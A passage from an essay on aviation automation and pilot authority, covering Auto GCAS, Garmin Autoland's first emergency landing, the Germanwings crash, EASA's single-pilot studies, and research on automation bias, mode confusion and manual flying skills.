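Acting late also avoids interrupting pilots who know what they're doing. Until the last few seconds, a low pass over a ridge may look the same as a flight into it. A system that pulled up early would interrupt a lot of legitimate flying and give pilots a good reason to switch it off. The engineers therefore made doing no harm their first requirement, not impeding the pilot their second, and preventing collisions their third. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighter fleet, says the system should activate only when it is needed to prevent a collision with the ground. By that criterion, any activation is a nuisance if the aircraft would have cleared the ground anyway.

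The system can't meet this criterion perfectly. An F-16 can pull as much as 9 g, so an alert pilot could sometimes start the recovery later than the software would and still miss the ground. That is one reason to have an override, and Defence Blog reports that the system has one.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s saved since September 2014. The evidence is unusually good for cases where the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving, because it's hard to see what else would have saved them. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind, but confirming that figure would require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the saves.

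This record doesn't transfer easily to airliners. Airline pilots rarely turn hard enough to lose consciousness. An airliner also can't climb over a ridge as steeply as a fighter, so an automatic recovery would have to begin earlier, when the crew might still have a good plan of its own. Airliners' terrain warnings usually come early enough for an attentive crew to respond, which also weakens the case for letting the machine take over.

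### Garmin Autoland and its first emergency

Autoland, also made by Garmin, takes over for much longer than Auto GCAS. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, stops on the runway and shuts down the engine. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of more than 15 models had it, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026).

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that it can also start automatically if it detects erratic flying and the pilot then fails to respond, or if nobody responds after an automatic emergency descent. King Air Magazine gives the timings for the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop. If nobody touches the Garmin controls for 20 minutes, a message appears. It turns amber after another minute and red 30 seconds later, and then Autoland starts. If cabin pressure fails above 20,000 feet, the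 autopilot turns left and descends to 15,000 feet. The crew then has one minute to act before Autoland starts.

Autoland can act without a pilot's consent, but the pilot can overrule it. One press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button cancels it, according to Garmin's launch announcement in AviationPros, *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. If someone cancels it by accident, the display shows passengers how to turn it back on.

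Emergency Autoland also has much less information than a pilot would. It doesn't detect other traffic, follow controllers' instructions or check for closed runways. FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, warns that it doesn't account for equipment and construction on the runway when choosing an airport. These gaps are acceptable if nobody would otherwise be flying the aircraft, but harder to accept if two capable pilots are at the controls.

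The first real emergency, on 20 December 2025, appears to have been a flight of that kind. A King Air B200 with only its two pilots on board was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. Autoland flew it to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely.

Statements from two US agencies do not establish whether the pilots could fly. The Federal Aviation Administration said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the emergency system had been activated, Sweeney and Ali (2025) reported in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, said only that it was gathering information to decide whether to investigate, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*.

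The pilots were probably able to fly. Their operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says they could. In its statement, which appears in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), both pilots put on oxygen masks at once and then chose to leave Autoland engaged. They were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. The operator has an interest in this account, but other evidence fits it. Another pilot heard someone report the loss of pressure, seemingly through an oxygen mask. AOPA reported that dashcam video after the landing showed two people who had left the aircraft unaided, and that fire officials said nobody needed treatment.

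The operator says the emergency descent and Autoland "automatically engaged exactly as designed" when the cabin pressure fell too low. If the aircraft followed the sequence in King Air Magazine, the crew also had a minute after the descent to stop Autoland from starting, which the operator doesn't mention. They may have let that minute pass deliberately or because they were busy, which matters for judging how freely they chose.

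Buffalo River cited section 91.3, which gives the pilot in command final authority, to justify leaving the machine in charge. This use of the rule is reasonable, although it goes against the system's intended purpose. In *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator, Franklin (2021) says pilots shouldn't use Autoland when they are fully able to land. The operator also complained that the system was all-or-nothing. A crew might reasonably want a machine to fly the descent while they chose the airport and spoke to controllers, but Autoland didn't allow that.

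Meanwhile, a synthetic voice was announcing "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The tower controller told another pilot that the King Air had no working radio, and made way for it, assuming it would stop on the runway. *ATM Consideration*, from the international air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, notes that systems that change an aircraft's path without the crew's input also affect controllers' work. Here, controllers were relying on a message that was probably false, and the system could not report that the pilots were awake and had decided to let it land the plane.

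### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked the door and changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The autopilot flew the aircraft down for about ten minutes, until it hit a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

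Defenders of absolute pilot authority have to explain why it should have extended to that descent. They can reply that the co-pilot wasn't the pilot in command and had no right to crash the aircraft, but he had control, and an aircraft that responds to whoever is at the controls will respond to someone who has locked the captain out. Captains have done the same. Investigators concluded that the captain of a Mozambican airliner deliberately crashed it in 2013, killing 33 people.

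The safety systems described so far would not have stopped the co-pilot. The descent stayed within the A320's flight envelope. Auto GCAS and Autoland both let the pilot override them, and he would have done so. Only a system that the pilot can't switch off is certain to stop a determined pilot.

In 2006, Boeing received a patent for an autopilot meant to defeat hijackers, which nobody on board could disconnect once it was engaged. But somebody must be able to engage it, and that person then has the power the pilot has lost. A hijacker could get the codes to engage it, or an employee could sell them. Attackers might also transmit false satellite-navigation signals that cause the system to classify a safe approach as dangerous.

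Governments could also misuse remote control of aircraft. In 2021 Belarusian controllers used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk, where police arrested a dissident journalist on board. They had to deceive the captain, who might otherwise have refused. A government with remote control of the aircraft wouldn't have needed the captain's cooperation.

A lock had already failed in this way on the Germanwings flight. Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, but on that flight the door prevented the captain from getting back into the cockpit.

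Wrongful lockouts could be a bigger problem than murderous pilots, because such pilots are so rare. Suppose two of the 244 million flights in NASA's ten-year estimate had a pilot who meant to crash, and a lockout system stopped both but also wrongly took control once in every ten million flights. It would lock out about 24 innocent crews. Most of those flights might still land safely, but a system that had wrongly locked out its crew might make other errors too.

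More modest measures would have made the co-pilot's plan harder. An autopilot could reject a target altitude below the surrounding mountains, although he could still have flown down by hand. Keeping a second person in the cockpit whenever one pilot leaves might have stopped him without giving a machine any new power. European regulators recommended this after the crash and later made it optional.

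### When overruling is defensible

The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability, when the machine is about to step in, that the pilot really is about to cause a disaster. Let *H* be the harm if nobody stops the pilot, and *W* the harm of overruling a pilot who was right. Overruling does less expected harm when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

This suggests four conditions for a defensible system.

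The machine should act only against a danger that its sensors can identify and that almost no pilot could have a good reason to choose, such as flying into the ground. It should not veto a captain's route or choice of diversion airport, even if its own choices are usually better, because the captain may know about a sick passenger or a closed runway that is missing from the machine's data.

Waiting until the last moment before the machine intervenes raises *p*, since a pilot with a good plan would normally have acted by then. Auto GCAS does this well. Autoland doesn't wait for the last moment in the same sense, so its cancel button is essential.

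**Immediate return of control.** A wrong intervention that lasts three seconds usually does less harm than one that lasts until landing, although near the ground three seconds can be enough to cause a crash. A lockout against murderous pilots can't meet this condition, because returning control to the pilot would defeat its purpose. The lockout would therefore need a much higher *p*, and nobody has shown how a machine could read a pilot's intentions that well.

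**Proven reliability.** Without evidence of how often the machine is right, *p* is a guess. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded real-world activation by mid-October 2026. Even a system that worked just 5 per cent of the time could succeed on its first attempt, so a single landing proves very little. It would take 299 successes in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a system works at least 99 per cent of the time. Test flights and simulations can supply many of those trials, but only for the emergencies that engineers thought to include. Successful landings also don't show how often the system takes over when it shouldn't. Measuring that requires records from ordinary flights, including those that needed no intervention.

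## The case for a machine as a crew member, and what single-pilot trials found

A good first officer notices what the captain has missed, says so, and picks up work before anyone asks, but rarely takes the controls away from the captain. Researchers in human-AI teaming want software that behaves the same way. A tool that only answers questions is little use to a pilot who doesn't know what to ask, and a safety system that intervenes only in the last few seconds is too late for most mistakes.

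Aircraft manufacturers go further and argue that an airliner won't always need two pilots at the controls if machines can do enough of the second pilot's work. In 2025 a study for EASA examined whether flying that way would be as safe as flying today. It concluded that nobody can currently show that it would be, which leaves open whether it would be less safe.

### What a machine colleague would do

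In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues described what automation would need to be a "team player." The partners have to commit to a common goal, be predictable to each other, accept redirection, and maintain a shared understanding of what is going on.

Suppose a passenger collapses over the Atlantic and the captain decides to divert to the nearest airport. A search tool will give the runway length when asked, but a machine teammate would also infer that the goal is now to get the passenger to a hospital quickly. It would detect that crosswinds had closed the airport and alert the captain unprompted. If the captain then chose an airport further away because the city had a better hospital, the machine would drop its own suggestion and calculate the fuel needed. This is roughly the virtual co-pilot described in EASA's Level 2B.

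The most direct benefit would be less work for the pilots. A machine could handle routine radio calls or work through a checklist while the pilot flew, and it could check the pilot's entries as a colleague does. It might also let one pilot sleep during cruise while the other flew with the machine's help, which is the idea behind extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would remove the second pilot from the aircraft.

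Manufacturers also point to a shortage of pilots. Boeing forecast in 2025 that airlines would need 660,000 new ones over twenty years. Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so that some can rest. In theory, two pilots could fly these routes by taking turns sleeping.

But the benefits of more rest and fewer pilots compete. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic gain from eMCO while the legal limits on pilots' working hours stay the same. Airlines would save money if two pilots could work longer flights than the law now allows. The extra sleep would then at least partly offset the longer day, and pilots might end up no better rested than before.

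### Why call it a teammate?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks it is a mistake to call a machine a teammate. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that designers should build powerful tools that people control, rather than model machines on human colleagues. Computers can't share responsibility for what a team does, as human teammates do. The comparison also encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do better, such as searching huge databases and reading sensors that outperform human senses.

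Shneiderman thinks a good design can have plenty of both automation and human control, so he objects to scales, like the ten-step one from 2000, on which more of one means less of the other. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can change the settings.

Defenders of teaming can reply that team members needn't be equals. A first officer is a full member of the crew and still works under the captain's command. They can also say that a tool which waits for instructions will never catch an error its user hasn't noticed. But tools can take the initiative too, which weakens this second reply. Ground-proximity warnings have interrupted pilots for fifty years, and people still consider them tools.

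Most of what the teaming researchers want is compatible with Shneiderman's view. An assistant can report that an airport has closed, give its source, and accept a correction whether or not its makers call it a teammate. The label matters when somebody uses it to justify removing a pilot. Software that works well with a pilot on a routine flight may still be unable to do what the second pilot is there to do when something goes wrong, so regulators have to judge it by how it performs in those situations.

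### The European study

Manufacturers approached EASA about both concepts, and the agency commissioned research with European Union money. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) led the work, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the simulator experiments. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organisations consulted, along with European and international pilots' associations. Because the subject was so sensitive, the project avoided conferences and social media and set no target for scientific articles. Its findings have therefore probably had less outside scrutiny than their influence warrants.

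The researchers used a concept the manufacturers had outlined. It requires that the autopilot is on, nothing important has failed, and the crew expects no trouble ahead. The pilots brief each other, and one rests for a segment of 120 to 150 minutes. If something goes wrong, the pilot at the controls ends the segment and calls the other back.

Many airlines already let pilots nap in the cockpit, so a two-pilot cockpit sometimes has only one pilot awake. European guidance allows a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. Hilditch (2020) tracked 44 pilots at one long-haul airline, who took controlled rest on 46 per cent of 239 flights. But the proposed single-pilot segments would be around three times as long, and airlines would plan them in advance, whereas pilots use controlled rest when they are unexpectedly tired.

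### A sick passenger and a closed airport

In September 2024, nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes two scenarios that every crew faced, in which the pilot in command left the cockpit to rest and the other pilot flew alone. The resting pilots stayed awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and the researchers brought them back two or three minutes after they were called. To imitate the effects of having just woken up, they could not touch anything or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

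On a simulated flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew called about a passenger who felt dizzy. Ten minutes later he was unconscious, and ten minutes after that he seemed to be recovering. Five minutes later, in the last call, a doctor on board wanted to land as soon as possible. Lisbon was the obvious airport to divert to, but strong crosswinds closed it during the scenario. The notice of the closure went to the pilot flying alone.

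The pilots generally coped well with the workload, and their median rating for mental demand while alone was 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Four of the nine asked the captain to return after the first or second call, and the other five waited until a diversion was unavoidable. Those who asked early tended to have less work, because they could share the decision. But several pilots said they would have waited longer in real life, and one named operational pressure as the main reason for not waking a colleague. Pilots have a reason not to interrupt a colleague's planned rest if their airline relies on it.

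Three of the five who waited chose a diversion before the captain returned. Two of those choices were sound. The third pilot had overlooked the closure and was heading for Lisbon. The crew caught the mistake only after the captain came back and they reviewed the decision together. They then changed the destination to Faro. The mistake would have delayed them by only a few minutes, but they could have discovered it much later, on the approach.

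Zon and Roelen cite this case as an example of how vulnerable a lone pilot's decisions are. It is a good example, but in another crew in the same experiment, a captain who had already returned to the cockpit also chose Lisbon at first without noticing the closure. Having two pilots present didn't prevent that error, though the crew ended up choosing Rabat. A second pilot seems to give the crew another chance to catch a mistake before it matters.

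Software should also be good at catching this particular mistake, because comparing a chosen airport with a list of closed ones doesn't require judgement. The incident could therefore equally support the case for an electronic copilot. But a human colleague checks far more than that, including whether the plan makes sense for this passenger on this day. According to Zon and Roelen, a machine could cross-check some predictable tasks, but current technology can't cross-check every task and decision. Whether newer language models can be trusted with the rest depends on how often they are wrong.

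### Two hydraulic failures

The other A350 scenario was harder. On a flight to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated about ten minutes after the captain had left, so the pilot had to call him back. As soon as he returned, a second system began to lose fluid. The aircraft now had almost no hydraulic power and depended on an electrical backup. The captain was in his seat but not yet allowed to help, and the other pilot had a long list of procedures to complete.

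Median mental demand rose to 7.9, and fell only to 6.8 once the captain could take part. Ratings varied widely, with two of the pilots flying alone giving the highest possible score and two giving zero. This suggests either that people experience the same emergency very differently or that some don't like to admit it was hard.

In 11 of 18 runs across the two scenarios, Niedermeier and Buch recorded the returning captain using the aircraft's computers or joining in decisions before the 15 minutes were up. This did no harm in the experiment, where everyone was awake, but on a real flight it could put someone who is still half asleep in charge of an emergency. These early interventions aren't surprising, because the rule requires a captain to sit still while a subordinate struggles with two failed hydraulic systems.

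The returning captains were also confident that they understood what was happening. The researchers used a questionnaire that adds pilots' ratings of their understanding and spare attention, then subtracts their rating of the situation's demands. In the medical scenario, the captains' median score just after returning was 49.6 out of 70, compared with 39 for the pilots who had been there throughout. The captains probably didn't know more. People can't report facts they don't know they have missed, so this kind of self-rating may be least reliable when someone has just come back from a break.

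Neither scenario included a comparison group of two pilots who stayed in the cockpit throughout, so the results can't show how much of the workload or how many of the errors came from flying alone. An earlier NASA experiment, reported by Randall Bailey and colleagues in 2017, did make that comparison. It found that airline pilots flying a simulator alone had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and that they rated safety and their own performance lower. The pilots still managed to deal with the failures in every crew arrangement.

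### Waking up to an engine fire

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and poor thinking people have just after waking. Zon and Roelen say it can last up to 35 minutes, a figure from earlier literature, not from the project's own experiments. The evidence for pilots is thin. Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon reviewed the research in *Sleep inertia* and called any extrapolation to pilots' performance "hypothetical."

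DLR tried to measure the effect in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). It planned for ten crews to visit twice, so that each could be compared with itself, but after ten months of recruiting it had five crews, who came once each. The pilots arrived at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours of sleep. From 6:30 the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, with electrodes on his face to record his sleep.

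Two crews completed the full two-and-a-half-hour segment, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes after it ended. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. The fire started three minutes later. The first officers with usable sleep recordings had slept for an average of 38 minutes and had been awake for about four minutes.

| Action, in average minutes after the fire warning | Segment ended as planned (2 crews) | First officer woken early (3 crews) |
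|---|---|---|
| Thrust lever to idle | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

Crews with a newly woken pilot completed all the urgent tasks about as fast as the other crews. They took longer to clear the warning, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but Fischer and colleagues don't consider that step time-critical. These results are the study's best evidence that interrupting a pilot's rest need not be dangerous.

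The evidence is still weak. In one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer decided that he wasn't fit to act, and the captain did both jobs successfully, though he said it took more effort. That crew's speed therefore partly reflects how well a captain can manage alone. The conditions were also fairly favorable. The first officers whose sleep could be measured woke in the morning from the lightest stage of sleep. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be worse. Sleep inertia also tends to affect accuracy more than speed, and the experiment mainly measured speed.

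The pilot who stayed awake may be a bigger worry. Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. They were bored, and they avoided moving about or calling the cabin so as not to wake their colleague. Some of this was due to the experiment, because the researchers had woken them in the night and then not allowed them coffee or snacks. The experiment also didn't compare them with two pilots who stayed awake together. But one captain said that, in an emergency, he might be in a worse state than the person he had just woken.

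### Noticing that a pilot has stopped flying

A second pilot is also there to notice if the first one becomes ill or falls asleep. Sudden, complete incapacitation is very rare. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite a rate of about one medical incapacitation per 22 million flight hours. In the project's own survey, pilots reported noticing a subtler incapacitation in a colleague about once every 500 hours.

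The gap between those rates is very large, although the survey didn't define "subtle" and the answers probably include ordinary exhaustion. If the survey is even roughly right, a monitoring system that detects only an unconscious pilot would miss nearly all the cases that colleagues now pick up. A colleague can notice that someone is sweating, has made an odd input or is slow to answer, and then ask a question.

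Zon and Roelen say that a machine would have to match a colleague's average detection time of 90 seconds. This number deserves less weight than their report gives it, because it comes from a single simulator study published in 1971, in which detection took from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could match a human at detecting the full range of problems. Cameras that track the eyelids may not work well with sunglasses or in poor light, and pilots are likely to resist sensors that collect data about their bodies.

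Regular visits from the cabin crew would help, but if someone looked in every 15 minutes and the pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the crew would take an average of seven and a half minutes to discover it, five times as long as a second pilot would. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

How much a delay matters depends on where the aircraft is. In cruise, with the autopilot on, a delay of several minutes might do no harm, because the aircraft can keep flying until the other pilot takes over. But if the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

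On a flight with only one pilot, incapacitation could also happen just before landing, when a delay of a few seconds might be too long, and there would be no second pilot resting on board to call. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American data from the 1980s in which 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all 51 recorded cases. The charter figures may leave out lone pilots who recovered in time, and they predate systems like Garmin's Autoland, but they still show how much depended on having another person there.

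Toilet breaks are a mundane obstacle to single-pilot flight. Healthy pilots take one a little more often than every two and a half hours, and a lone pilot can't leave the controls. A pilot who can't wait must leave somebody who has just woken up in charge of the cockpit, and Zon and Roelen say the absent pilot then has to count as incapacitated.

### What "cannot be demonstrated" means

Zon and Roelen concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" between eMCO and normal operations "can currently not be demonstrated." EASA adopted the conclusion, but only within the limits of the research and with the current cockpit design as the reference.

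The sentence leaves open whether flights with one pilot resting would crash more often. Nobody estimated an accident rate, and the experiments were far too small to produce one. A few successes prove little, as with Autoland's single emergency landing. Even if all nine A350 crews had performed perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 28 per cent, thousands of times more than airlines can accept.

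The conclusion also rests on reasons that don't depend on sample size. When one pilot is asleep, the other has nobody to check their work, and Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that fully makes up for this. They also expected incapacitation to go unnoticed for longer. Unless something compensated for these problems, they would make eMCO worse than today's flights. Aviation rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a safeguard, so an unanswered question counts against the proposal.

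The study also provides little evidence about whether a machine can be a good crew member, because none of the crews flew with one. They used simulators of existing aircraft, with paper checklists for the new procedures. Manufacturers told the researchers that future aircraft would monitor the pilot and support the briefings, but gave no details of how these systems would work, so the researchers couldn't judge whether the systems would be good enough.

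### The replies, and what EASA did next

Supporters of eMCO can fairly object that the experiments removed the second pilot without adding the replacement. This is the strongest reply available to Airbus, which had been working with Cathay Pacific on long-haul flights with one pilot in the cockpit for much of the cruise. Reuters reported in 2021 that the two companies hoped to start these flights in 2025. But the objection is weaker coming from manufacturers, because they could have supplied the missing details. Zon and Roelen also report that manufacturers based their proposal partly on automation "already available in the cockpit," which is close to what the experiments tested.

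Airbus has argued publicly that planned rest would reduce fatigue. The study gives this some support, because the two first officers who had a full rest period slept for an average of 99 minutes. Afterwards, one was clearly less tired than his captain, but the other was just as tired. Any benefit must also be weighed against the effect on the captain, who spends those hours alone.

Pilots' unions read the study as confirmation of their position. In 2023, American, European and international pilots' associations had formed a coalition against reduced crews. The study's conclusion supports keeping two pilots for now, but not ALPA's broader claim about all future automation.

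EASA has since moved closer to the unions on timing but has not accepted their principle. Its rulemaking will concentrate on new technology for flights that still have two pilots, including a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor pilots for fatigue or incapacitation, and protect against security threats. Security is a problem for eMCO because it would routinely leave one person alone at the controls, as the Germanwings co-pilot was. EASA would consider using these systems to justify a smaller crew only after they had proved their value on two-pilot flights.

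Long-haul flights also depend on other countries' acceptance, so a European decision alone wouldn't settle the matter for them. In 2022 more than 40 countries asked ICAO to help work out how airliners could fly safely with one pilot. Some of them may not want to wait for EASA to complete its sequence.

The sequence still makes sense because it would produce the evidence the study lacked. With both pilots awake, an airline could record whether the software detected a captain's drowsiness before the first officer did, how many wrong entries each of them caught, and how often the software raised a false alarm. The second pilot would still be there when the software failed. Those flights would show much less about how pilots behave after two hours alone with the software, so somebody would eventually have to test that separately, with far more than five crews.

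## Whether pilots stay aware and skilled when automation does the work

Nearly every design described so far relies on a pilot to step in when needed. A pilot with final authority has to recognise when to use it, a pilot whom a machine has overruled has to fly on afterwards, and a pilot with an electronic colleague has to catch that colleague's mistakes. If years of watching computers fly leave pilots bad at these tasks, that is a problem for all three positions. Defenders of pilot authority would ask for more hand-flying. People who want machines to overrule pilots would take this as proof that pilots are a weak safeguard. Supporters of machine crew members would want software that keeps the pilot involved.

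### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for worrying comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
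2. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
3. People gain and keep all three by running the process themselves.
4. Automation stops them from running it.
5. Operators therefore lose the abilities they need for a takeover, and they need more skill than usual at that moment, because something has gone wrong.

Better automation can therefore leave people less able to take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the most spending on training that person.

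Monitoring is also hard. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. Bainbridge inferred that monitoring had to be left to alarms, and asked who would notice if an alarm failed. Nobody noticed the failed alarm at Detroit in 1987. She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 did much the same in 1985.

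One of her points applies even more to AI assistants than to autopilots. Designers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and weigh them faster. For the same reason, a person can't check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

Cockpits differ from control rooms. Airline crews regularly take off, land, talk to air traffic controllers and train in simulators, while a plant operator on a quiet night may touch nothing for hours. The third premise could therefore be true of only some piloting skills.

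### Failures that people miss

Raja Parasuraman, one of the researchers behind the ten-step scale of automation, tested how well people monitor automation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation on a computer. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges every ten minutes, and the participants had to catch any that the software missed. For one group, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9.

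People with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80 per cent of its misses. People with the consistent software caught far fewer, with no significant difference between those using the better version and those using the worse one. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the monitoring software. The people who had used consistent software improved, but they still didn't catch up with the other group.

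Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants in total. When participants had other tasks besides watching the gauges, a difference in how well they caught failures with the two kinds of software appeared after about 20 minutes. They caught failures very efficiently with either kind when watching the gauges was their only task. This complicates Bainbridge's claim about vigilance, because people could watch a reliable machine for a half-hour session if they had nothing else to attend to, though pilots usually do.

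Both groups had been told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so the instructions explain some of the misses but not the gap between the groups. It is also sensible to look less often at something that rarely needs attention. A bigger limitation is that the software missed one fault in eight, which would be far too unreliable for aviation. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the problem would persist at 99 per cent reliability or more, but they didn't test reliability that high.

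### When the machine is silent or wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, without checking other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine even though other instruments contradict it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick with 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid and half had only the instruments. In the published results, students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97 per cent of the same events for those without it.

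*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, which reports a comparison of this kind, also found that people with an aid did modestly better on the events where it worked. Whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. If it raised correct responses by 3 percentage points when it worked and lowered them by 38 when it didn't, it would have to work on about 93 per cent of events for the gains to offset the losses.

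In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only when they looked back through the data, so it doesn't show that a sense of responsibility prevented errors. Still, the study suggests that making a captain legally responsible for a flight may not be enough to make the captain check the computer.

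The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A crew could therefore honestly tell an accident investigator that several instruments had shown the same problem when only one had.

Having a second person to catch such mistakes did not help in a study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation missed and to follow its wrong directions. This weakens the argument for two pilots, though only for this type of error. In EASA's A350 experiment, however, one crew noticed that it had chosen a closed airport when the two pilots reviewed the decision together.

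Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors, perhaps because it is easier to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that both novices and experts show the bias and that training can't prevent it. Given Skitka and colleagues' results, the conclusion about training seems too strong for commission errors but about right for omission errors.

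### Losing track of the mode

Automation can also work exactly as instructed, but in a mode the crew has forgotten or never understood. In 1994 Nadine Sarter and David Woods published an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-300 simulator. The pilots handled routine tasks well but had difficulty in unusual situations with little time to think, mostly because they lost track of the active mode or did not fully understand the system.

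Asiana Flight 214 got into a situation like this on 6 July 2013. The Boeing 777, with 307 people on board, was making a visual approach to San Francisco in good weather. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor was monitoring him. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, and they were too high. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed:

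| What the crew did or believed | What the aircraft was doing |
|---|---|
| The pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change while trying to get down to the correct path. | It started to climb, because the selected altitude was 3,000 feet, ready for a possible go-around. |
| He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. | The automatic throttle switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled speed. |
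| He believed the automatic throttle would keep the speed at the target of 137 knots. | It kept slowing, with the engines at idle. |
| The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but didn't start a go-around until below 100 feet. | It slowed to about 103 knots and hit the seawall in front of the runway. |

Three passengers died. None of the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed the change to HOLD. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but also cited the system's complexity and shortcomings in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. The airline's policy emphasised full use of automation and didn't encourage manual flying.

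The crash resembles the one at Bangalore 23 years earlier, where an A320's engines also stayed at idle while its speed fell. Better knowledge of the modes might have prevented both accidents. So might the simpler habit of checking the airspeed, because a pilot can see that it is too low without knowing why.

### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none practised navigating without the flight management computer.

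The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. During the arrival, they strayed from 8 per cent of their assigned speeds with the autopilot on and 15 to 23 per cent when flying by hand. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real one. They had more trouble in the go-around, a busy phase of flight, where they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

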